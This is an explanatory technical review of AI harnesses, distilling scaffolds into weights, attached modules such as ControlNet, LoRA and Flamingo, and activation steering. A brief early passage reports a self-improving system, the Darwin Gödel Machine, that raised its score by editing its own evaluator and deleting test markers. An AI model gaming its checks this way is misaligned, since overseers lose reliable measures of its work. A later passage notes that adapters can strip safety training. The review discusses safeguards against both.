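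*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models do this work. Each task fixes the target model and the starting harness, and the final score comes from tasks held back from the search, which guards against the inflation seen on Polyglot. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the starting harness scores 24.1%, while five existing harnesses score between 33.3% and 60.7% with the same model. An automated search could more than double the starting score and still do worse than the best existing harness. The 27-point spread among existing harnesses is much wider than most of the differences on coding tasks in earlier studies, so the small average effects in those studies may not hold for every model and benchmark.

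*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) goes further by having a single model solve the tasks and edit the harness, including the part that evaluates its work. Evaluators have bugs like any other software, so they need repairs. But a system that can edit its own evaluator can also raise its score by making the test easier, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did by deleting the markers. Any such repair needs to pass a check that the system cannot edit, such as a hidden set of known answers or review by a person.

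## Can a model learn to do without its scaffold?

Harness search improves the scaffold without changing the model's weights. Developers can also try the reverse and train the scaffold's procedure into the weights, so that one call replaces many. If this always worked, scaffolds would be needed only temporarily. Gai and colleagues tested the approach on networks small enough to train from scratch, then on a language model. They also proved that it fails for one kind of problem if a widely held conjecture is true.

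### Imitating a wrapped teacher

Gai and colleagues first train a base model *M* on correct examples of a task. They then put *M* in a scaffold, and the combined system, *A[M]*, acts as the teacher. They record the teacher's runs as text, including the wrong turns, and train a student model on these records. The student has to solve new problems in a single reply, without a scaffold. In the main experiments, the student is exactly as large as *M*, with two layers and about 0.68 million weights.

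One task is to write 64 brackets of four types so that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The other is Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5 × 5 grid with at most three walls. Each task also has an unfamiliar version, in which the rare bracket types become the common ones and the Sokoban solutions tend to be longer.

The researchers used two scaffolds. The backtracking scaffold has a verifier that estimates *V(s)*, the probability that *M* will finish correctly from state *s*. When *M* proposes step *a*, leading to a state with value *V(s, a)*, the scaffold undoes the step with probability

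*max(ε, 1 − V(s, a)/V(s))*

where *ε* is a small minimum. A push that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15% is therefore undone three times in four. The other scaffold is A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a queue of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and distance from box to target. *M* only narrows the search to its two likeliest moves at each position.

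On Sokoban, the backtracking teacher solved 76.5% of familiar puzzles and 60.5% of unfamiliar ones, and the A\* teacher solved 99% and 98%. Students that learned only from the records did worse than *M* on its own. Students that started as copies of *M* and trained on a mix of records and ordinary examples did about as well as *M*.

Gai and colleagues then looked for a flaw in the training. They varied the share of ordinary examples from 0% to 100%, the number of records from 1,000 to 20,000 and the length of training from 3,000 to 8,000 steps. They also tried four formats for the backtracking records, several random seeds and records from unfamiliar puzzles. Adding ordinary examples helped up to a share of about 30%, but only by undoing the damage from training on records alone. None of these changes brought a student of *M*'s size up to its teacher's level.

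The A\* gap is less surprising given that ordinary code does most of the teacher's search. A\* would find a solution without *M*, whose suggestions only make the records about 36% shorter. The student doesn't have that code, so it has to keep the queue, add up the distances and choose the next position itself. The backtracking student similarly has to work without the verifier, which in one version tries out 1,000 completions to judge a single state.

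### More capacity, less to learn, or more steps

Larger students did better. The researchers trained students of up to 11.5 million weights, and the largest outperformed the backtracking teacher on Sokoban. The gap between the students and the A\* teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but none closed it.

A simpler scaffold also narrowed the gap, though the evidence is thinner. On the bracket task, this scaffold deletes the last four symbols whenever a verifier flags a mistake, and has *M* rewrite them. Gai and colleagues report that a student of *M*'s size matches the teacher's accuracy on familiar sequences, but *M* alone already gets 94.7% of those right, so there is little room to improve. On unfamiliar sequences, *M* gets 65.0%, the best student 68.0% and a teacher with a perfect verifier 87.3%. The student also still needs some scaffolding, because it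 only writes a marker to request a deletion, and software does the deleting.

In an arithmetic experiment, a three-layer network learned to write out the first *L* steps of a 20-step calculation before answering. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept one that an exact checker accepted. Without the scaffold, accuracy rose with *L* and jumped between 18 and 19 steps. It matched the accuracy with the scaffold only when the network wrote out at least 19 of the 20 steps.

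### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues repeated the experiment on competition problems with Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above writes a new solution from the attempts directly below it. With four branches at each point and three levels below the top, the tree takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

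A single call solved about 31% of the test problems, and the 85-call tree solved 43.6%. Students of the same size levelled off near 36%, keeping about two-fifths of the gain. Those trained on three-level trees did much worse. Training used a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. A higher-rank adapter, which has more trainable weights, gained only 2.2 points, and retraining every weight also made little difference. A student with 4 billion weights surpassed the teacher, which is consistent with the smaller student lacking capacity. But the larger model was presumably better at mathematics to begin with, so it may not have learned to reproduce the tree at all.

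Scaffold runs can be too long for this kind of training. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model for writing Olympiad proofs, did not clearly improve with trees of five to seven calls. A 40-call tree did help, but a full record of one run is about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the 262,000-token context window that Gai and colleagues considered for training. They did not train a student on such records.

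### A problem about routes

The proof concerns whether a network of nodes joined by one-way links, called edges, contains a route from one given node to another. A node can stand for a position in a puzzle and an edge for a legal move.

Suppose a graph has five nodes, A to E, with the edges A→B, A→C, C→D and D→E, and the task is to decide whether E is reachable from A. The model only answers questions of the form "is there an edge from *u* to *v*?", which it can look up. The scaffold runs breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the nodes it has reached and, in each round, queries the model about edges from the most recently reached nodes to those it has not reached.

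| Round | Newest nodes | Lookups | Edges found | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 4 | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | 1 | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |

The search finds the answer in nine lookups. If the last edge ran from E to D instead, the same nine lookups would not reach E, and the scaffold would output "no". For *N* nodes, the search needs about 3*N* bits of memory and at most *N*² lookups, because each node is among the newest only once.

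The student receives the whole list of edges and has to answer without the search. Any reasonable network could learn to do this for five nodes. The difficulty is that routes get longer as graphs grow, while the number of layers stays fixed. Complexity theory makes this precise by sorting problems into classes:

- AC⁰ contains problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.
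- TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.
- L contains problems that an ordinary program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length.
- NL allows the same small memory, but the program may guess, and the answer is yes if some sequence of guesses leads to yes.
- P contains problems that an ordinary program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

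Each class contains the one before it. For the circuit classes, Gai and colleagues also require that a program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for every input length.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Looking up an edge is in AC⁰, so the model's part of the work is about as easy as computation gets.
2. Breadth-first search turns those lookups into a correct answer in polynomial time, so the model and scaffold together solve the problem.
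3. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers computes only what TC⁰ circuits can. A short chain of thought, with a length proportional to the logarithm of the input length, doesn't change this. For an input of a million symbols, a chain of 20 binary symbols has only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions. A circuit can check them all side by side, which adds just two layers.
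4. Reachability is NL-complete, meaning that an AC⁰ circuit can translate any problem in NL into a question about routes. If the student could always answer such questions, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe that it does not, although nobody has proved it.

### What escapes the theorem

The theorem rules out a student that is right on every graph of every size. A student can still be right on nearly all the graphs anyone gives it, and a larger student can handle larger graphs. A fixed network may also be able to reproduce a scaffold that does less than a full search.

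The biggest exception is a long chain of thought. With 1,000 binary symbols instead of 20, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, far too many for a circuit to check in parallel. Gai and colleagues cite work showing that a model can carry out graph search itself if its chain of thought is long enough. Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, whereas the Qwen experiment was run with the model's reasoning mode off. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what a current reasoning model could absorb.

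It doesn't fully explain the Sokoban results either. The students wrote out the entire search log, which is a long chain of thought, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Perhaps two layers are too few to compute each entry of the log accurately, or perhaps the logs are hard to learn from. The success of larger students is compatible with both explanations.

### Students that beat their scaffold

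In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) report the opposite outcome. Their student model, Qwen3-8B, answers a problem without help. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the material a harness assembled for that problem, then rates every token of the answer, and training shifts the student towards the tokens the copy rates highly. This corrects the student's own mistakes, whereas Gai and colleagues trained their students to copy finished records.

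One harness classifies texts by drafting a label, looking up similar labelled cases for and against it, and then deciding.

| | Criminal charges (F1 score) | Chemical reaction types (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Base model in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Trained student, no harness | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Trained student in the harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

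The student outperforms the harness used to train it, and putting the harness back makes the student worse. But the harness used labelled cases during training, and in a parallel experiment on mathematics it had access to the reference solutions, so the student could learn from more than a search procedure. On the chemical task, ordinary reinforcement learning did nearly as well. The seven-point lead on criminal charges is better evidence that the student learned something from the harness itself. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model can learn a habit such as breaking a problem into steps, but that no training method can replace live access to tools.

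Two other methods withdraw the help more gradually, and neither removes the harness completely. *Harness Annealing* (2026) trains a model with four nested harnesses, from one with only tools to one that adds stored state, a fixed workflow and verification. It removes the layers one at a time. In *EvoIn* (2026), an agent first improves the harness, then rewrites the recorded runs so that they no longer depend on the improvements. The model trains on the rewritten runs and is then tested with the original harness.

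### The narrowing spread on coding tasks

If models are learning to do what their scaffolds do for them, the choice of scaffold should matter less with each generation. The survey by Guo and colleagues seems to show this for SWE-bench Verified. The table leaves out scores that companies reported with their own private harnesses.

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
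| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 3 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The lowest score in the last row is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5, so the 4.4-point spread reflects a change of model as well as a change of harness. In the survey's figures for Opus 4 alone, the harness with that lowest score is 5.6 points above mini-SWE-agent. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent and the much larger OpenHands are 0.8 points apart. Adding Anthropic's own harness, at 80.9%, would widen the row's spread to 7.7 points.

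The wide spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is just as fragile, because it depends on a single entry labelled June 2024, which probably used an earlier version of the model than the others. The other five harnesses scored between 49.0% and 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, almost the same as for Opus.

High scores also leave less room for differences. Going from 33.6% to 53.6% removes 30% of the failures. The same reduction starting from 73.2% would add only 8 points, so about three-quarters of the apparent narrowing could happen even if harnesses were as useful as before. Guo and colleagues warn that reasoning settings and retry limits differ between sources and that the table is not a controlled experiment.

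Their data from Terminal-Bench 2.0 show no such convergence. Among 20 models with at least three harnesses each, the median spread between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%, both wider spreads than the older GPT-5's 15.7 points. These are public leaderboard entries, and some of the harnesses were probably tuned for the benchmark.

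### Better-matched comparisons

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode under the same conditions. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. If outcomes vary between reruns as much as Liu and Han found, this 3.3-point drop could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

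The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a whole program from scratch. Weaker models gained little from OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3 points and the strongest Qwen model 8.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug-fixing, which would reduce their need for a harness on those tasks. If so, models would be absorbing the harness's role one kind of work at a time.

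*LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares harnesses with a direct call to the model on tasks with very long inputs. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5% in its best harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60% to 68%. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of failures removed, which was 38.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which started at 10%, the share was only 17%. A harness can also hurt a strong model. On one task, OpenCode cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to zero.

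The choice of measure can even determine whether a trend appears. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses, including their own, on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, their harness's lead over the best rival fell from 0.46 to 0.07 as the models grew, while the spread across all five harnesses rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The lead shrank because a rival improved, and the spread stayed wide because one harness did badly at every size. Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't settle whether harnesses matter less for larger models. Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds failed on GAIA.

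### What could wither and what could stay

The case that models can learn to do without scaffolding is strongest for habits. A harness can remind a model to plan, test its work and try again after an error, but training can instil these habits too. Dan and colleagues found that, for a given harness, programming language and run length, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task. A model that does this unprompted no longer needs the reminder. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent nearly tied, though mini-SWE-agent is only about 100 lines of code, which suggests that strong models already do much of what older harnesses spelled out.

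Training can't replace tools and stored data, because a model can't learn in advance what is in a file that someone changed this morning. Exact computation is also more efficient outside the network. Breadth-first search on 1,000 nodes can take up to a million lookups, which a short program finishes in about a second. A model writing one token per lookup would fill a million-token context window. The ProgramBench results suggest another reason scaffolds will last, since people give stronger models harder work, and on harder work the stronger models benefited more from the larger harness.

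Both expectations may therefore be right about different parts of the scaffold. A model may learn the workflow in training but still need tools, outside checks and storage. It may also do some of the programmer's work without learning to do the search itself. With a command line, it can write breadth-first search in a few lines and run it, so the theorem's limit on what it can work out unaided matters much less.

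## Attaching trained modules to a frozen network

Training a scaffold's procedure into a model changes the weights the model uses for everything else it does. Engineers can instead freeze those weights and train a module attached to them. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced one such module, ControlNet, which lets a sketch, a human pose or a depth map (an image recording how far away each point is) control the layout of a generated picture. The base model is Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. A prompt such as "chef in the kitchen" controls what appears in the picture, but the chef's exact pose is hard to specify in words.

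### A copy joined through zeros

Stable Diffusion's network has an encoder of 12 blocks of layers, a middle block and a decoder of 12 blocks. ControlNet freezes all 25 blocks and makes a trainable copy of the encoder and the middle block. The copy receives the same noisy image as the original, plus the sketch or pose. ControlNet then adds the copy's 13 outputs to the signals that enter the frozen decoder.

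The copy joins the original through "zero convolutions". These layers multiply the numbers at each image position by a set of weights and add a constant, and all the weights and constants start at zero. Let *F(x; Θ)* be a frozen block with weights *Θ*, *Θ_c* the weights of its copy, *c* the new input, and *Z₁* and *Z₂* two zero convolutions. The output is

*y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))*

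Suppose each signal is a single number, the block multiplies its input by 3, *x* = 2 and *c* = 5. The frozen block outputs 6. *Z₁* turns 5 into 0, so the copy also receives 2 and outputs 6. *Z₂* turns that 6 into 0, so the total is 6 + 0 = 6. *Z₂* outputs 0 for every *x* and *c* before training, so the combined network initially produces exactly the same images as Stable Diffusion. If *Z₂* started with a random weight such as 0.5, the total would be 9, and the frozen decoder would receive numbers unlike those it was trained on.

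### Why the zeros can learn

Training adjusts a weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. In a layer that computes *wz + b*, the gradient for *w* depends on the input *z*, so *w* can move away from zero as long as *z* is not zero. Suppose the output should be 7, the error is ½(*y_c* − 7)² and the learning rate is 0.01:

| | Weight of *Z₂* | Weight of *Z₁* | Copy's multiplier | Output |
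|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| After one step | 0.06 | 0 | 3 | 6.37 |
| After two steps | 0.098 | 0.0057 | 3.0008 | 6.61 |

*Z₂* learns first because its input from the copy is already 6. *Z₁* and the copy start learning one step later because they can't affect the output while *Z₂* multiplies the copy's result by zero. If the copy had also started at zero, *Z₂* would have received only zeros, and no weight would ever have changed.

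The pictures look good throughout training, but the model starts to follow the sketch abruptly, usually within 10,000 steps. In one run this happened at step 6,133.

### Testing the parts

Zhang and colleagues compared ControlNet with two simpler designs, using no prompt, a vague prompt, an accurate prompt and one that contradicted the sketch, such as "delicious cake" for a house. ControlNet worked in all four cases. A light version, which replaced each copied block with a single layer, failed with no prompt or a vague one. The other design kept the full copy but randomly initialised the connecting layers. It performed about as poorly as the light version, apparently because noise had ruined what the copy had learned earlier.

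Those judgements rest on sample images, and the measured differences are smaller. Twelve people ranked pictures made from 20 sketches (5 was the best rank). ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch, against 3.93 and 4.09 for the light version. In another test, software recovered the layout from each generated picture and compared it with the requested one. The overlap was 0.35 for ControlNet and 0.32 for the light version, while real photographs scored 0.58. The copy therefore seems to matter most when the prompt doesn't say what the sketch shows and the module has to infer it. Zhang and colleagues published no scores for the version with random connecting layers, so the case for starting those layers at zero depends on the sample images and the mathematics.

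The module can also misread a sketch. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, it apparently mistook a sketch of a glass of water for an aerial view of farmland, and even the prompt "a glass of water" did not fully correct the generated image.

### Data and computing time

The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images for one type of layout map to 3 million for edge drawings. Training on the edge drawings took about 600 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Each training step needed about 23% more memory and 34% more time than training Stable Diffusion without the module. These increases are modest for such a large addition because the frozen encoder needs no gradients.

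Stable Diffusion's developers had made a depth-controlled version by further training the original weights on more than 12 million images, which took thousands of GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task on 200,000 images in five days, using a single consumer graphics card. Twelve people studied labelled examples from both systems and then tried to tell which system had made each of 200 new pictures. They were right about 52% of the time, close to chance. The pictures evidently looked alike, but the test did not measure how accurately either system followed the depth map.

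Each training image needs a matching control, a requirement that *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) identifies as a key limitation. Zhang and colleagues could get these controls by running edge, pose and depth detectors over existing images, but controls that no detector can extract would need examples made by hand.

### LoRA: a small change to a large matrix

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds far fewer weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix *W* and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

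*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 trained numbers, about 0.4% as many. But every change *BA* makes to the layer's output must be a mixture of the same eight directions.

LoRA starts *B* at zero and *A* at random values, so *BA* is zero and the model is unchanged at first. *B* can learn immediately because it receives non-zero inputs from *A*, just as *Z₂* does from the copy.

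A rank-4 LoRA adapter on some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A company could therefore store 100 customised versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. It can also compute *W + BA* once and store the result, so the adapter adds no delay. An older kind of adapter, which inserts extra layers, slowed GPT-2 by 20% to 30% on short single requests. A merged LoRA gives the same answers as the detachable version, but it is in effect a fine-tuned model.

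Whether such a small update is enough depends on the amount of training data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA at its usual ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed its capacity. The two results are partly compatible, because the earlier study included training on about 20 billion tokens.

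Where the modules are attached also affects the results. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines Lab got better results from adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights, even when it trained about the same number of weights.

Reinforcement learning worked with rank-1 adapters. An attempt graded only as right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. By comparison, a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers. In the distillation experiment by Gai and colleagues, however, a higher rank helped little, so capacity is not always the obstacle.

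LoRA also saves computation. For an *N* by *N* matrix, full fine-tuning needs *3N²* multiplications per token, and LoRA needs *2N² + 6Nr* at rank *r*. With *N* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

### Flamingo: images for a text model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, connected a frozen language model to a frozen image network. One trained module condenses each image or video into 64 lists of numbers. New cross-attention layers, placed between the language model's existing layers, let each position in the text draw on the parts of the image that are relevant to it. If *h* is the language model's internal state and *G(h, v)* is what a new layer computes from *h* and the image information *v*, the state becomes

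*h + tanh(α) · G(h, v)*

The gate *α* is a single trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the language model initially behaves as it did before the modules were attached. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so training can adjust *α* from the first step.

An attached module isn't necessarily small. The largest Flamingo has 80 billion weights, 70 billion of which belong to the language model it was built on. Flamingo beat the best systems fine-tuned for those tasks on 6 of 16 image and video tasks when given 32 worked examples in the prompt.

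Alayrac and colleagues tested the design on a 3-billion-weight version, using a combined score relative to the best published results:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 70.7 |
| No gate | 66.5 |
| Language model's weights trained too | 62.7 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 57.8 |
| No training on web pages that mix text and images | 53.4 |

Training the language model's weights made Flamingo perform worse, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Removing the web pages that mixed images and text from the training data caused the largest drop, so the frozen design still depended heavily on suitable data. Flamingo used 43 million of these pages and about 2 billion image-text pairs, far more data than any ControlNet used.

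### What freezing guarantees

All three designs let users restore the base model by removing ControlNet's copy, subtracting LoRA's *BA* or setting Flamingo's gates to zero, though subtracting *BA* after a merge may leave rounding errors. None of the designs guarantees that the model behaves as before on other inputs while the module is attached.

The toy ControlNet shows this after one training step. It outputs 6.37 instead of 6 even when *c* = 0, because *Z₂* passes on part of what the copy computes from *x*. For *x* = 4, which was not in the training data, it outputs 12.73 instead of 12. LoRA leaves the output for an input *x* unchanged only if *BAx* = 0. At rank 8, this is true of any *x* at right angles to all eight rows of *A*, but ordinary inputs almost never meet that condition exactly.

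Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion scored 6.09 alone and 15.27 with ControlNet following a layout, on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. They caution that a module with no effect would get the best score, and that controlled images are harder to generate. Some of the loss in quality therefore comes from making the image follow the layout.

In language models, LoRA reduces forgetting but does not prevent it. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA preserved abilities outside the training subject better than full fine-tuning or common safeguards such as weight decay. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that adding a penalty during training reduces forgetting further. The penalty worked better when more datasets represented the old abilities, so a developer has to decide in advance which abilities to protect.

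### Several adapters at once

Adding two separately trained adapters to a frozen weight matrix *W* gives *W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂*. Each adapter then operates on signals that the other has changed, which it never did in training. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
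|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Four adapters, full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Four adapters, half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |

Halving the adapters' strength restored nearly all the lost accuracy in school mathematics but left programming almost 7 points below the base model. Interference can't fully explain the losses, because adapters used on their own lowered the score in three of six tests. They clearly raised it in only one, by one point.

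Using an adapter with the wrong base model can also cause losses that look like interference, because *BA* corrects one particular *W*. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and including it increased the loss in school mathematics from 9.2 to 21.7 points in a controlled comparison. Of 80 public adapters that Aharon and colleagues sampled, only 7.5% both matched their declared base model and made a non-negligible change to it. Reports of severe interference may therefore be exaggerated if the researchers didn't check their adapters for these problems.

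Adapters can still interfere with one another when their updates are mathematically separate. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced adapters to act in directions at right angles to one another, but their effects, such as an object's identity and a visual style, still did not separate cleanly, presumably because later layers mix the directions again. Choosing adapters for each input looks more promising. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives irrelevant adapters almost no weight and finds little sign of destructive interference, though its developers evaluated the method themselves.

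ControlNets can be combined by adding their outputs. Zhang and colleagues used a pose and a depth map together to control one picture, without any extra weighting. They also attached ControlNets to other people's fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining. The evidence for both results is example images, which give little indication of how often such combinations fail.

### Safety training

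A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, so training an adapter can weaken that behaviour. Researchers have seen this happen even when the new training data were harmless. Training on ordinary questions with helpful answers rewards the model for complying, but doesn't check whether it still refuses to help with a weapon. Aharon and colleagues cite SaLoRA, a 2025 LoRA variant designed to preserve safety training. They also warn that their own checks would pass an adapter built to remove safeguards. Developers need to repeat safety tests with the adapter attached because the base model's results may no longer apply.

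### What is in use now

ControlNet is still used for specialised images. *Beyond Edge Maps* (2026) attaches two ControlNet branches to one frozen network to turn maps into satellite pictures, and *Text2Thermal* (2026) uses ControlNet for thermal images. Many newer image generators are transformers without Stable Diffusion's encoder-decoder design, and methods such as EasyControl and OmniControl serve a similar purpose for these models. For video, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes VACE, which feeds reference frames, source video and masks into a frozen transformer through one adapter.

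LoRA has become a standard way to customise language models. A single server can keep many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results with a widely used training library. Full fine-tuning is still better when the new data exceed an adapter's capacity.

The use of attached modules has declined most for image input. Many leading models now learn from text and images together, though *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents Flamingo as the template for adding vision to a frozen language model. Joint training can develop both abilities at once, but it leaves developers no module they can detach to restore an earlier text-only model. Similarly, some image generators now accept a picture and a written editing instruction directly. *NumeriKontrol* (2025) adds a module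 to this kind of editor so that users can specify the size of a change with a number, because words alone convey it poorly.

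## Reading and steering a network's internal activations

LoRA and ControlNet change a network's behavior but don't show how the network produces it. Other attached modules read or edit the activations inside its layers, and researchers hope they will make models easier to understand and control. Comparisons published since 2025 show that a module can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly, and that a plain instruction in the prompt often controls a model better than any of these modules.

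### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer, for one position in the text. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for texts with some property and close to 0 for texts without it.

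A steering vector *v* changes *h* to *h′ = h + αv*, and a negative strength *α* pushes the model away from the property. The simplest way to find *v* is to run the model on texts with the property and texts without it, average the activations in each group and subtract:

*v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)*

Both methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled activations. It is a small network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

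*z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)*

*ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec*

The function *σ* sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀*

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and *‖z‖₀* counts the active features. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

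### Steering in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contain only two. Two formal texts produce the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two casual texts produce (1, 1) and (1, −3), which average to (1, −1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives *v* = (3, 4), and dividing *v* by its length, 5, gives the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

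A new sentence has *h* = (2, 0). Its score along *u* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, nearer to the casual average of −0.2 than to the formal average of 4.8. Adding 3*u* moves *h* to (3.8, 2.4) and raises the score to 4.2, so later layers receive an activation close to that of a typical formal text. Adding 10*u* instead moves *h* to (8, 8) and raises the score to 11.2, more than twice that of either formal text, and later layers may not process it sensibly.

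Steering can also have side effects at moderate strength. If a later layer uses the first number to set the reply's length, steering toward formality also changes the length, because it raises the first number from 2 to 3.8.

A probe can classify the same four texts perfectly and still be useless for steering. The first number is at least 3 for the formal texts and 1 for the casual ones, so a probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −2 classifies all four correctly. But if later layers use only the second number to determine formality, adding any multiple of (1, 0) won't change how formal the output is.

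Now suppose an SAE has a formality feature with the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8). For *h* = (3.1, 3.9), a feature value of 5 gives the reconstruction (3, 4) and an error of (0.1, −0.1). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer by fixing the feature at a chosen value *α* and adding the error back, so that the edit does not also replace the activation with an imperfect copy. If *z_f* is the feature's original value, this works out as

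*h′ = h + (α − z_f)d*

With *α* = 8, the result is (4.9, 6.3). Steering with an SAE therefore also adds a vector. It differs from difference in means in how it finds the direction and in how the amount added adjusts to the text.

### Three claims about a module

When researchers report that a module has found a concept inside a network, they may mean any of three things:

- The module's output correlates with the concept, which accuracy on new texts can establish.
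- Editing the activations along the module's direction changes behaviour, which requires an intervention and a look at the output.
- The direction explains the computation, because the network itself uses that quantity to get from the input to the answer. An edit should then change the results that depend on the concept in a predictable way and leave the others alone.

The probe with *w* = (1, 0) shows only a correlation. Pushing the activation to (8, 8) may well change behaviour, but that would be weak evidence of how the network normally produces formal text, because the network never reaches that activation on its own.

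### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen or so methods on detecting concepts and steering towards them. They used the chat versions of two open-weight Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google trained for these models.

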